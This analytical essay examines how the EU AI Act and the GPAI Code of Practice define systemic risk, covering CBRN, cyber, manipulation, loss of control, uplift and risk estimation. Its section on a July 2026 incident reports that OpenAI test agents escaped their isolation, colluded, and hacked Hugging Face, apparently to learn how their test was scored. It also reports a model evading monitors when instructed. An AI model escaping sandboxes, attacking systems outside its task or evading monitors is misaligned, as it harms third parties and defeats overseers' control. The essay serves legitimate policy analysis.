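Article 34 of the DSA names four broad categories of systemic risk that every platform must assess, but sets no threshold for how widespread or severe a harm must be. For developers of the most capable AI models, the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) is more specific, naming four risks that its signatories must always assess. The chairs who led the drafting expected these duties to apply to only about 5 to 15 providers, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, because they understood systemic risk as specific to the most advanced model capabilities.

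A capability hazard may come from an ability, such as finding flaws in software, or a tendency, such as ignoring instructions. A single use may be enough to cause great harm, as in the pathogen case, so a developer can't conclude that a model is safe just because it has few users.

The Code draws a similar distinction in its list of characteristics that can contribute to a systemic risk. A risk may grow with a model's capabilities or with its reach. It may also be "asymmetric", meaning a few people or events can cause disproportionate damage. The pathogen is a clear example. One risk can have several of these characteristics, so developers do not have to classify it under either capability or reach alone.

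### The four specified risks

Appendix 1.4 of the Code describes the four risks as follows:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks: a model may make an attack or an accident possible. It could do so by "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" or by letting them do much more damage, at any stage from designing a weapon to using it.
- Loss of control: this means "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Possible causes include deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in the model's goals.
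- Cyber offence: a model may enable "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", for example on critical infrastructure. Lower barriers and greater damage both count here too.
- Harmful manipulation: this is the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", aimed at "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers". The Code is especially concerned about long conversations and about influence that people cannot detect.

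In none of these cases does the model's ability cause harm by itself. The table sets out what else has to happen.

| Risk | What must be true for harm to occur | How many uses it takes | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | The model helps with a step that would otherwise have stopped the person, who also obtains the materials and completes the other steps | One person's use may be enough | An attacker or, in an accident, a careless user |
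| Loss of control | The model has both the ability and the tendency to go beyond its instructions, has access to tools, and nobody stops it in time | One run, though it may involve many copies of the model | Nobody with bad intentions; someone only has to start the task |
| Cyber offence | The model can exploit a flaw that the target's owner has not fixed | One attack, which the attacker can repeat on other targets | An attacker, or the model acting outside its task |
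| Harmful manipulation | People believe the model and act on what it tells them | Usually many conversations, but perhaps one if the target is powerful enough | Usually a campaign or government, and then the people it persuades |

Appendix 1.3 of the Code lists 14 capabilities that may be sources of systemic risk. Some correspond directly to the four risks, such as skill in cyberattacks, CBRN weapons or manipulation, and the ability to evade human oversight. The others are the abilities to:

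- infringe fundamental rights persistently and seriously;
- operate autonomously, learn new tasks and plan far ahead;
- reason about itself, including whether someone is testing it;
- copy or improve itself, or automate AI research;
- process several kinds of media, use tools and control physical systems.

Many model capabilities are harmless alone. Processing images is an ordinary feature, but a model that can also operate a computer can use it to read the screen and keep working without a person's help.

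The ten tendencies, which the Code calls propensities, include misalignment with human intentions or values, using capabilities in harmful ways, disregard for the law, and seeking power or resisting changes to goals. Two others are colluding with other models and coming into conflict with them. The remaining three are false output, discriminatory bias and unreliable performance, which look more like the harms that the DSA covers. One biased answer may prevent one applicant from getting a job, but it takes many such answers to affect society. The Code also treats the circumstances of a model's use as sources of risk, including its access to tools, the level of human oversight and the number of users.

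### Uplift

Uplift is what a model adds to what a person could do without it. If an amateur with a library and a search engine has a 2 in 1,000 chance of producing a dangerous pathogen, and a model raises this to 10 in 1,000, the uplift is 8 in 1,000. The same model might raise an experienced virologist's chance from 500 to 501 in 1,000, because the virologist already knows most of what the model can explain.

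A test of the model alone would not show this difference. The model might answer every question in a virology exam correctly, but if a textbook contains the same answers, withholding them would protect hardly anyone. Researchers can measure uplift by giving one group the model and another group only ordinary tools, then comparing how well they do. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, mentions such human uplift studies among the evaluation methods developers can use under the Code.

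The baseline for measuring uplift is hard to choose. The Code suggests analysing what other models on the market can do as one way to gather information about a risk. If a rival's model already raises the amateur's chance to 9 in 1,000, a developer could argue that its own model adds only 1 in 1,000. If several developers each made a small addition, the amateur's chance could rise a great deal without any of them reporting much uplift. Comparing against a person who has no AI model avoids this problem, but it holds each developer responsible for help that an attacker could get elsewhere.

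Uplift also requires a person for the model to help. A loss-of-control case may not involve one, so testers have to look at how often the model exceeds its instructions and what it could do if it exceeded them.

### Cyberattacks

The public evidence is strongest for cyberattacks, partly because testers can build a network and let a model attack it without hurting anyone. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones". A full attack on it takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take people 20 hours. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), AISI reports that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

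In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview did better, finishing the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts. It was also the first model to finish an attack on a second network, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts.

These networks were easier targets than most real ones. The models started with access, nobody defended the networks, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems once it has access. However, AISI limited how much computation the models could use and expects they would do better with more.

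The tests measure what a model can do alone, so they are only indirect evidence of uplift. Someone who couldn't carry out any of the 32 steps would gain a great deal from a model that sometimes completes all of them. An experienced attacker would mainly save 20 hours of work, which is a large saving for anyone who wants to attack a thousand companies. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that sceptics of Mythos point to GPT-5.5, which was on par with it on a range of cyber benchmarks. This is mainly a reason not to treat Mythos as unique, and it suggests that the ability was already spreading to other developers.

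On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its forthcoming model Astra. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it classified Astra as its first model at the Critical level.

"Critical" is a category in OpenAI's own safety framework and has no status in EU law. A model qualifies if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and develop working attacks on them without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal. In expert-led tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks.

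Irregular's outside evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), was more cautious. It concluded that offensive use of the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that the capabilities observed did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The two assessments may be compatible, since either condition is enough for the Critical level and attacking one program is easier than defeating all the defences of a well-run organisation. Still, OpenAI both wrote the threshold and decided that Astra had crossed it. It released the model two days later, having judged that its safeguards reduced the risk enough.

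### The attack on Hugging Face

A model's abilities do not show whether it will use them without permission. The best evidence on this comes from an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the cyber skills of several models working as agents, using software tools to carry out long tasks. The agents got past the controls that were supposed to isolate them from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes their actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks and reports that they were operating under reduced safeguards.

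OpenAI invited researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had been communicating, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored. METR had to rely heavily on AI agents, which it calls "often-unreliable", to analyse the huge volume of records, so its more detailed findings are less certain.

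This attack could happen without anyone at OpenAI intending it. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company did not know its agents were hacking Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had also missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

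It is less clear whether this was a loss of control in the Code's sense. For several days OpenAI did not reliably direct its agents, which is one part of the definition. But a company that fails to notice what a model is doing may still be able to shut it down. The incident also fits the description of a cyberattack, so the four risks can overlap.

The incident complicates the idea that one use is enough. The model mainly responsible was an internal research model with no customers, and in that sense there was only one use, by one company for one set of tests. But according to METR, the agents together achieved things that none of them could have achieved alone. The danger therefore depended on the number of copies running at once rather than the number of users.

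OpenAI's later tests suggest that models can become more capable of cyberattacks while becoming less inclined to attempt them. The company simulated the conditions of the July evaluation and gave models an opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving their task. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attempted an attack in 56% of the tests, while the more capable Astra never did. A developer that looked only at cyber skill would have judged Astra the more dangerous of the two. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra can sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers instruct it to, which makes good behaviour in a test somewhat less reassuring.

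### Persuasion needs an audience

Harmful manipulation is less clearly a capability hazard than the other three risks. Researchers can measure how well a model persuades someone in a single conversation, but manipulation damages an election only when it persuades many voters.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with either an AI model or a person without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI model about something unrelated to politics.

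The models changed people's views more than any of the human groups did, beating ordinary members of the public by 8.2 percentage points, professional canvassers by 5.9 and elite debaters by 4.6. The debaters still did worse after eight hours of coaching. Their disadvantage disappeared only when the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a person, which cut the number of checkable claims it made from about 37 per conversation to 12. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, so a model may not need to be truthful to be convincing.

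In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with the control group, those who had talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more, and those who had talked to a professional canvasser gave about 7 pence more.

Most of the effect faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants from the first three experiments again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. The researchers also found no remaining effect on donations after about four and a half months.

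A 1.9-point shift means little for one person, but it might matter in a close election if it affected several million voters. Someone would first have to get those voters to talk to the model. Participants in the first three experiments were paid, and their conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the number of people who see a message usually varies far more than its power to persuade them, so exposure can matter more for mass persuasion. Manipulation of a whole population is therefore best understood as a capability that causes harm through dissemination, even if the audience builds up through separate private conversations rather than one viral post.

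Uplift is still useful here. A campaign without AI can hire canvassers, so the gain from using a model is the 5.9 points per conversation by which the models beat them, not the whole effect. The larger gain may be in cost. The study paid its canvassers £140 an hour, and few campaigns could afford enough of them to talk to every voter. A model makes it much easier to reach that many people, so its capability belongs in the developer's assessment even though the harm depends on reach.

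The Code's reference to high-stakes decision-makers is an exception. A single conversation could do enormous harm if a model persuaded a minister to order a military strike or a safety inspector to approve a dangerous system. The experiments provide little evidence about this risk, because their participants were members of the public with no such power and no advisers to consult.

### A dangerous model that may not be "general-purpose"

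The Code covers manipulation, although manipulation depends on an audience. ESM3, an AI model for designing proteins, may be a capability hazard that the Code does not cover. Users give it part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and it predicts the rest. This could help scientists develop vaccines and treatments, but it might also help someone design a biological weapon.

In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. For example, if an attacker had a 50% chance of completing each of seven independent steps, the whole attack would succeed 0.8% of the time. If the model raised four of those chances to 75%, the attack would succeed about 4% of the time, or about five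 times as often.

But the result depends heavily on the steps the model does not affect. If the attacker has only a 1% chance of succeeding at one of those steps, the same help raises the overall chance from about 0.016% to 0.08%. Qureshi and colleagues accept that their ratings are subjective and have not been validated by experiment, and that their chain simplifies obstacles such as getting into a laboratory. They also cite researchers who think current biological tools are unlikely to increase the real-world risk. ESM3 would probably help a trained biologist more than an amateur, who might also need a chatbot.

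The AI Act's systemic-risk duties apply only to general-purpose models, even if other kinds of models are dangerous. The Commission's guidelines suggest that a model is general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. ESM3 generates proteins, so it appears not to meet this test. The guidelines also list models of physical systems as an example of models that are not general-purpose.

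Qureshi and colleagues argue that ESM3 at least passes the compute test. They report that training the smallest version, which anyone can download, took 1.07 × 10^24 operations. This figure looks much too high. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each unit of training data. Their figures of 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion units give a total of about 6.5 × 10^21 operations. The freely available version may therefore fail both tests, although it is the version whose use the developer can control least.

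The law is less clear than the guidelines, which are not binding. The AI Act doesn't specify whether a model that performs many tasks within biology has "significant generality". Annex XIII, which the Commission must consider when it designates a model below the compute threshold, even lists biological sequences as a type of input or output. But the Commission can designate a model only if it is already general-purpose.

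Qureshi and colleagues think the easiest option is for the Commission to interpret "general-purpose" more broadly and then designate ESM3, preferably while revising its guidelines. Lawmakers could also amend the Act so that a specialised model can qualify directly because of its capabilities, but that would take much longer.

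## The AI Act's definition, clause by clause

ESM3 may escape the AI Act's systemic-risk duties because it isn't general-purpose. Developers of models that are general-purpose, and advanced enough to have these duties, must still work out which of a model's dangers count as systemic. Unlike the DSA, the AI Act defines the term. The definition in Article 3(65), which the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* reprints in an appendix, is one long sentence with four parts:

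- Specificity: the risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models".
- Market impact: it must have "a significant impact on the Union market".
- Cause: this impact must come either from the models' reach or from harm, actual or reasonably foreseeable, to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- Propagation: it must be possible for something to spread "at scale across the value chain", which runs from the model's developer, through the companies that build products on the model, to the people who use them.

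The specificity clause reflects a capability view, that the danger lies in what a model can do. The mention of reach in the cause clause reflects the opposite view, that it lies in how many people use the model. The list of protected interests fits both views, since a pathogen and a biased hiring tool can both harm people's health or rights. The propagation clause mixes the two, because "at scale" suggests a large audience but the value chain includes companies and products as well as users.

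The two views do not have equal weight. Reach and harm to the listed interests are alternatives, so a model with few users can qualify if the harm is serious enough. But the risk must always be specific to high-impact capabilities, so a risk that comes only from a model's popularity falls outside the definition even though it satisfies the cause clause.

### Weapons and false content in one recital

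Reach is more prominent in the recital that explains the definition. The official text, on the European Commission's *Recital 110* page, lists "the dissemination of illegal, false, or discriminatory content" as an example of systemic risk, alongside major accidents and disruptions of critical sectors. The phrase resembles the wording of Article 34 of the DSA. A longer list follows, starting with misuse, loss of control, weapons and cyberattacks, then bias, disinformation and threats to privacy. The recital also states that systemic risks increase with both capabilities and reach, without ranking the two.

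A court can use a recital to interpret an article but not to override it. False content is therefore a systemic risk under the AI Act only if it meets the conditions in Article 3(65), including specificity.

The next recital, Recital 111, is harder to reconcile with the definition. It says that systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities", but the same sentence treats a model as presenting systemic risks if it has either high-impact capabilities or a significant market impact due to its reach. If such risks always result from high capabilities, it is unclear why reach alone should be enough.

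Article 51 partly explains this, since the Commission can designate a model for its impact as well as its capabilities. Under Annex XIII, the Commission must presume a high market impact once a model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Reach therefore helps determine which models the law covers, but matters less in determining which of their risks count as systemic.

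### Three readings of "specific"

Hacker and colleagues describe three ways to understand the specificity clause. They differ in what must be special about the most advanced models:

- The category of risk: only advanced models create this type of danger at all. Older models can already help with cyberattacks and disinformation, so these categories would fall outside the definition.
- The level of risk: the danger may exist in older models, but it is significantly greater in advanced ones.
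- The mere presence of a capability: advanced models have the ability that creates the danger, even if many other models have it too. Producing text would be enough, so false answers and discrimination could qualify.

Suppose an older model creates a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a cyberattack that costs €1 billion, while a new model creates a 1 in 1,000 chance of one that costs €2 billion. The expected damage rises from €100,000 to €2 million a year, so on the level reading the risk is specific to the new model's capabilities. Suppose also that biased answers cause €50 million of damage a year whichever model people use. That is 25 times the expected damage from the new model's cyberattacks, but on the same reading it isn't a systemic risk, because advanced models don't make it worse.

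Hacker and colleagues adopt the level reading, although they would prefer a more open definition. That reading fits the AI Act's general concept of risk, which combines the probability and severity of harm, and Recital 110's statement that systemic risks increase with capabilities. The presence reading fits less well with Article 51, which links high-impact capabilities to benchmarks and training compute. Those measures would make little sense if ordinary text generation were enough.

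The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) also count against the presence reading. They describe systemic risks as specific to the most advanced models, and they allow a provider to establish that its model presents no such risks by showing that it lacks high-impact capabilities. The provider's argument works only if less capable models cannot, in the legal sense, present systemic risks. But only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

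They do not choose between the category and level readings. But the category reading would exclude some of the four risks that the Code requires signatories to assess, because older models could already assist cyberattacks and persuade people to some extent. The level reading is therefore the most convincing of the three. Its weakness is that the guidelines do not specify how much greater a risk must be in advanced models.

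The European Commission also treats "high-impact capabilities" as a level that changes over time, because the most advanced models keep improving. Suppose a 2025 model and a 2028 model give an amateur exactly the same help with a pathogen. The 2025 model may be among the most advanced of its time, while the developer of the 2028 model can argue that its model is far behind. Hacker and colleagues call this a "moving target problem" and worry that older models will lose their classification although they remain just as dangerous. The guidelines reduce that concern somewhat, because they compare a model with others at the time its provider notifies the Commission and describe no automatic exit for models that later fall behind.

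The European Commission also does not let a developer avoid the classification by adding safeguards, which it counts as part of the developer's duty to reduce risk. Hacker and colleagues argue that a highly capable model with near-perfect guardrails might present no systemic risk. The Commission's position seems sensible, since users sometimes find ways around guardrails.

### Impact on the Union market

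The market clause could mean that only economic damage counts. That reading would suit a law about trade between member states, but it would be a poor test for damage to elections or privacy. Hacker and colleagues prefer a broader reading, in which the EU market includes the legal order that governs it, and therefore fundamental rights. They admit the wording isn't conclusive, because it still seems to require an effect on the market in addition to the harm to rights. They would delete the clause, and note that the DSA has no equivalent.

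In practice, the clause may exclude few serious harms. A pandemic closes businesses and disrupts trade, and a biased hiring tool stops employers from finding the best applicants. But a model that gradually weakened trust in elections could do great damage for years before any of it appeared in economic figures.

### Essential and contributing characteristics

Appendix 1.2 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* divides the characteristics of systemic risks into two groups. The three essential ones follow Article 3(65): specificity to high-impact capabilities, significant market impact, and the possibility that this impact will propagate at scale across the value chain. The six contributing ones describe risks that:

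- increase with a model's capabilities, or emerge only at the frontier ("capability-dependent");
- increase with its reach ("reach-dependent");
- develop faster than people can respond;
- trigger other risks or chain reactions;
- are difficult or impossible to reverse;
- let a few people or events cause disproportionate damage.

Cascades, which are central to most definitions of systemic risk in finance, are thus only a contributing characteristic here. So is reach, and this affects the balance between the two views. A capability-dependent risk comes close to meeting the specificity requirement, because a danger that is much greater in advanced models must in some way grow with capabilities. Reach does not help a risk meet this requirement, since the risk must still be specific to high-impact capabilities however many people use the model. Recital 110 mentions capabilities and reach together,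 but the Code in effect puts capabilities first.

Signatories to the Code must also list other possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society, then analyse the nature and sources of each one and decide which are systemic. The Code's examples include risks to non-discrimination and the environment, and risks from false content. A developer can remove discrimination from its list after this analysis, but it must always keep the four specified risks. Hacker and colleagues call this a fundamental rights gap and doubt that developers will pay much attention to risks outside those four.

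### What has to spread?

The AI Act addresses risks that spread from a model into the products built on it, while the DSA addresses risks that spread among a platform's users. Hacker and colleagues call the first kind of spread "vertical" and the second "horizontal".

A false polling date can spread both horizontally and vertically. It spreads horizontally when someone posts it on a social network and other users share it. If a model has learned the wrong date, and 300 companies have built news apps and voice assistants on that model, each product may give the wrong date to its own users. This is vertical propagation, and it happens even if nobody shares the date. If one of those users then posts the answer online, it can start to spread horizontally too. *AI Act and DSA* (Karathanasis, 2025) distinguishes the risks by whether they begin inside the model, before anyone has built an application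 on it, or in the operation and use of a platform.

A single biological attack is a hard case for the propagation clause. Suppose an amateur uses a chatbot to make a pathogen and releases it once, in one city, killing thousands of people. It would be strange if this did not count as a systemic risk, but the definition doesn't make clear what must propagate, and there are at least three possibilities.

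The definition might require the harm itself to spread through the chain of AI companies and products. A contagious pathogen spreads from person to person in homes and hospitals, not through that chain, and a toxic chemical would not spread between people at all. On this strict reading, even a very deadly attack could fall outside the definition.

The definition might instead require the model to spread, through copies or access for many customers. Most commercial models would meet this condition. But the attack needs only one user, and it would harm its victims just as much if the developer had sold access to ten laboratories instead of ten million people.

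The definition is best read as requiring that the capability can spread. If a company builds a study app on the model, the app may provide the same information about pathogens, and the amateur could get help there instead of from the developer's own chatbot. The danger then exists at many points along the value chain, even if only one person uses the capability to kill. Propagation only has to be possible, so a risk can meet this requirement before there is a second attack.

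The Code's wording does not fit this interpretation perfectly, because it refers to the spread of the "impact". But both the Code and Recital 110 explicitly include biological weapons, which a strict reading could exclude. The recital also mentions a single event that sets off a chain reaction affecting up to "an entire city". One attack can therefore be enough, even if it harms far fewer people than the significant part of the EU's population that the General Court had in mind when it interpreted the DSA.

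Under the capability interpretation, however, the clause would exclude very little. A general-purpose model is by definition one that developers can build into many products. If a capability only has to be able to pass into those products, almost every dangerous capability will meet the propagation test.

### Hallucination, discrimination and open weights

The table applies all four clauses to the attack and three other cases, using the level reading of "specific" and the capability interpretation of propagation.

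| Case | Specific to high-impact capabilities? | Significant impact on the Union market? | Through reach or harm to listed interests? | Able to propagate across the value chain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Doubtful: advanced models tend to make fewer errors, though perhaps more convincing ones | Yes, if many people and companies act on false answers | Mainly reach | Yes: products inherit the tendency |
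| Large-scale discrimination | Disputed: the evidence on model size and bias is mixed | Yes, for example in hiring and lending | Both | Yes: products inherit the bias |
| One bioweapon attack | Yes, if advanced models help significantly more than older ones | Yes, if the attack is serious enough | Harm to public health and security | Yes: many products may offer the same help |
| Model with open weights | Depends on what the model can do | Depends on the resulting harm | Either | Yes: the model itself spreads as people copy it |

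A model hallucinates when it presents false statements as true, such as by citing a court judgment that does not exist. Newer models generally hallucinate less. Hacker and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Chelli and colleagues that found rates of 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for GPT-4, both now old models. Hacker and colleagues still see a narrow argument that hallucination meets the specificity requirement, because an advanced model may present its errors more convincingly, with sources that look correct.

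If readers act on 10% of the older model's false statements, 100 answers lead to four mistaken decisions. The newer model makes fewer false statements, so readers would have to act on about 14% of them to make as many mistaken decisions. For the significantly higher risk this argument requires, such as twice as many mistaken decisions, they would have to act on about 28%. That is possible, but a developer would need evidence about readers as well as about the model.

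The Code lists hallucination as a tendency that can be a source of systemic risk. Hacker and colleagues take this to mean that hallucination may itself be a systemic risk, which slightly overstates the Code's position. A listed source creates a systemic risk only if the resulting danger also has the essential characteristics.

Discrimination has a better chance of qualifying. Suppose 500 employers use recruitment software built on the same model, and each screens 2,000 applicants a year. If the model leads employers to reject 1% of applicants because of their ethnicity, 10,000 people a year lose a fair chance at a job, and each employer might miss the pattern.

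Large-scale discrimination clearly meets the definition's requirements for market impact and propagation along the value chain, but it is unclear whether the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. Training can reduce open bias in larger models, while at least one study that Hacker and colleagues cite found that implicit bias increased with size in the GPT and Llama families. They conclude that large-scale discrimination qualifies as a systemic risk, partly because people use advanced models more widely and trust them more.

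This conclusion relies on the model's reach to satisfy a clause about capabilities. That works if employers choose the model because it is so capable, since its capabilities then cause the wider harm. The argument is weaker if they choose it because it is cheap or came with software they already had. A mediocre model could then discriminate against just as many applicants, so the risk would not be specific to the advanced one.

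Open weights are different because releasing a model is not itself a harm. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters, run the model and change it. Recital 110 includes release strategies and the potential to remove guardrails among the factors that influence systemic risk. A weak model does not pose a systemic risk just because 50 million people download it. But if a highly capable model can guide an amateur through producing a pathogen, open weights make its refusals easier to remove and make it impossible for the developer to recall every copy.

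This extra danger depends on the model's capabilities as well as on its release. If someone removes the refusals from two open models, only the more capable one then gives the amateur useful help. The European Commission accordingly notes that the AI Act's exemptions for open-source models, which cover some transparency duties, do not apply to models with systemic risk.

### Risks that depend on reach alone

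Some risks require wide use but no unusual capability. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) examines these risks. It is an external study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, and does not represent the Commission's position. One of its examples is a chatbot that tends to argue against AI regulation when asked about it. One biased answer matters little, but if 20 million people ask and the chatbot persuades one in 500, it has changed 40,000 opinions. Any reasonably capable language model could have such a bias.

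Röttger and colleagues think a model's reach alone is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. But they consider the risks from reach "almost certainly" present today, because so many people already use these models. Ordinary use is enough to produce these risks, whereas dangers from frontier capabilities more often involve deliberate misuse.

They propose that companies offering access to a model report how many people use it each month, so that the regulator can add up the figures. They would count only people who interact with the model directly. If one user posts a chatbot's false answer and five million people read it, the count includes only the user who posted it. They argue that counting every reader would make the model's reach practically unlimited. But leaving readers out means that the measure captures vertical propagation much better than horizontal propagation.

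The proposal also exposes a gap in the law. The Commission might designate a popular but unremarkable model because its reach gives it an equivalent impact. Its developer would then have to assess systemic risks, which Article 3(65) limits to risks specific to high-impact capabilities. If the model has no such capabilities, it is unclear what the developer would have to assess. Röttger and colleagues find most of the duties in a draft of the Code general enough to cover bias, but the gap in the definition remains.

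### Does the definition decide anything?

Carey argues that the AI Act makes the uncertainty about these models a permanent part of the law instead of resolving it. A developer that wants to know whether its model has high-impact capabilities must compare it with the most advanced models, and the answer can change as rivals release new ones. The compute threshold provides a number, but it does not identify the dangers lawmakers wanted to prevent. Carey borrows from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann in describing such provisions as "empty" formulas, which appear to settle a question but leave the decision to someone else.

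Developers helped draft the Code, and they assess their own models. Carey expects them to focus on risks they can quantify by technical means. He also points out that companies that build products on a model with systemic risk may have few duties of their own, even though people encounter the model's dangers through those products.

The best reply is that the law is much clearer about who has duties than about which risks they must assess. A developer can estimate its training compute before it starts, and must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold. Carey claims that the threshold rests on the false assumption that smaller models pose no systemic risk, but he gives too little weight to the Commission's power to designate such models, which he describes himself. The Commission can also change the threshold, and Recital 111 calls for additional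 benchmarks.

A fixed list of dangerous capabilities would have been easier to apply in 2024 but might already be out of date. Carey accepts that rigid rules make it harder for regulators to adapt, and he does not want to leave general-purpose AI unregulated. He also concedes that closing the blind spot by imposing more duties on companies that build on models could overburden small firms.

The reply is less convincing about the risks themselves. The Code names four that its signatories must always assess, but the final version's choice of these four supports Carey's prediction about fundamental rights, which he based on an earlier draft. If a model leads employers to reject applicants from one ethnic group, its developer must decide for itself whether the bias is specific enough to advanced capabilities to count as a systemic risk, and it has less work to do if it decides that the bias is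 not.

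## Frequent harms and rare catastrophes in risk assessment

Once a company has decided which dangers count as systemic, it has to judge how large they are. Both laws refer to the probability and severity of harm, the DSA in Article 34(1) and the AI Act in its definition of risk in Article 3(2). Multiplying the two gives the average harm to expect in a year, though neither law requires this calculation. The calculation is the same for a platform and a model, but it leads to two very different kinds of assessment.

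### Two risks with the same average

A hypothetical video app has 100 million users, and each year its feed causes a serious eating disorder in 1 of every 100,000 of them, or 1,000 people. A hypothetical AI model creates a 0.1% chance each year that someone uses it to start an epidemic with a million victims. The expected number of victims is also 1,000 a year, so the app and the model are equally dangerous by the formula that multiplies the probability of harm by the number of victims.

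The app and the model would have very different records. If the app's cases are independent of one another, its yearly total will be between about 940 and 1,060 in 19 years out of 20. The model's yearly total will almost always be zero, because the chance of a year without an epidemic is 99.9%. The chance of ten such years in a row is 0.999^10, or about 99%. The chance of at least one epidemic reaches 50% only after about 690 years.

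| | Video app | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected victims a year | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Victims in a typical year | About 1,000 | None |
| Victims after ten years | About 10,000 | None (99% likely) or at least a million (1% likely) |
| Visible effect of halving the risk | About 500 fewer victims in the first year | None: the chance of ten quiet years rises from 99% to 99.5% |

The last row is the most awkward for a regulator. If the app halves its risk by changing its feed, good medical data could reveal the improvement within a year or two. But if the model's developer halves its risk, there would probably be no visible change, because even a developer whose safeguards don't work at all has a 99% chance of going a decade without a catastrophe.

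### Samples of posts and years without an event

Researchers can estimate how common something is on a platform by checking a random sample. If 100 of 1,000 sampled posts are false, the estimate is 10%. Another 1,000 posts would give a slightly different estimate. The usual measure of this variation is the standard error, √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n), where p is the share of false posts and n is the sample size. Here it is √(0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 1,000), or about 0.95 percentage points. About 95% of samples give a result within 1.96 standard errors of the true share, so the margin of error is about 1.9 points either way, from 8.1% to 11.9%. A sample of 4,000 posts would halve the margin.

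Past years are the only sample for estimating the chance of an epidemic. If the yearly chance is p and stays constant, the probability of ten years without an epidemic is (1 − p)^10. This probability falls to 5% when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%. Ten years without an epidemic therefore establish, with 95% confidence, only that the yearly chance is below about 26%. At a million victims per epidemic, the expected number of victims could be anywhere from zero to about 260,000 a year.

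It would take about 3,000 years without a catastrophe to show, from that record alone, that the annual chance of one is below 0.1%. The calculation also assumes that the chance stays the same, which is unrealistic when developers release new models every few months.

The difference comes partly from whether researchers can collect more data, not from rarity alone. The feed seriously harms only 1 user in 100,000, so a random sample of 1,000 of the app's users would also have a 99% chance of containing no victims. But the app has 100 million users, and if researchers sampled 300,000 of them, they would have a 95% chance of finding at least one victim. Researchers can't enlarge a sample of years in the same way, so people who assess catastrophic risks have to divide the danger into steps, test the ones they can test safely, and ask experts about the rest.

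### False posts on six platforms

Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026) is a large sampling study. Science Feedback, a fact-checking organisation, and its partners examined six very large platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain during October 2025. They searched for posts on the war in Ukraine, climate change, health, migration and national politics, using about 100 keywords in each language. The searches returned about 3.3 million posts, with about 18 billion views in total.

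The researchers used a language model to filter out irrelevant posts, then drew 500 posts for each platform in each country. A post with a million views was 100 times more likely to enter the sample than one with 10,000, so the sample reflects what people saw. Professional fact-checkers then labelled each post. The table gives the share they judged false or misleading, with 95% intervals, and a broader share that includes abusive posts and "borderline" ones, which support a misleading story without making a clearly false claim.

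| Platform | False or misleading | Including abusive and borderline posts |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 25.0% (22.6–27.5%) | 43.2% |
| Facebook | 14.9% (13.2–16.8%) | 33.6% |
| YouTube | 12.3% (10.6–13.9%) | 27.0% |
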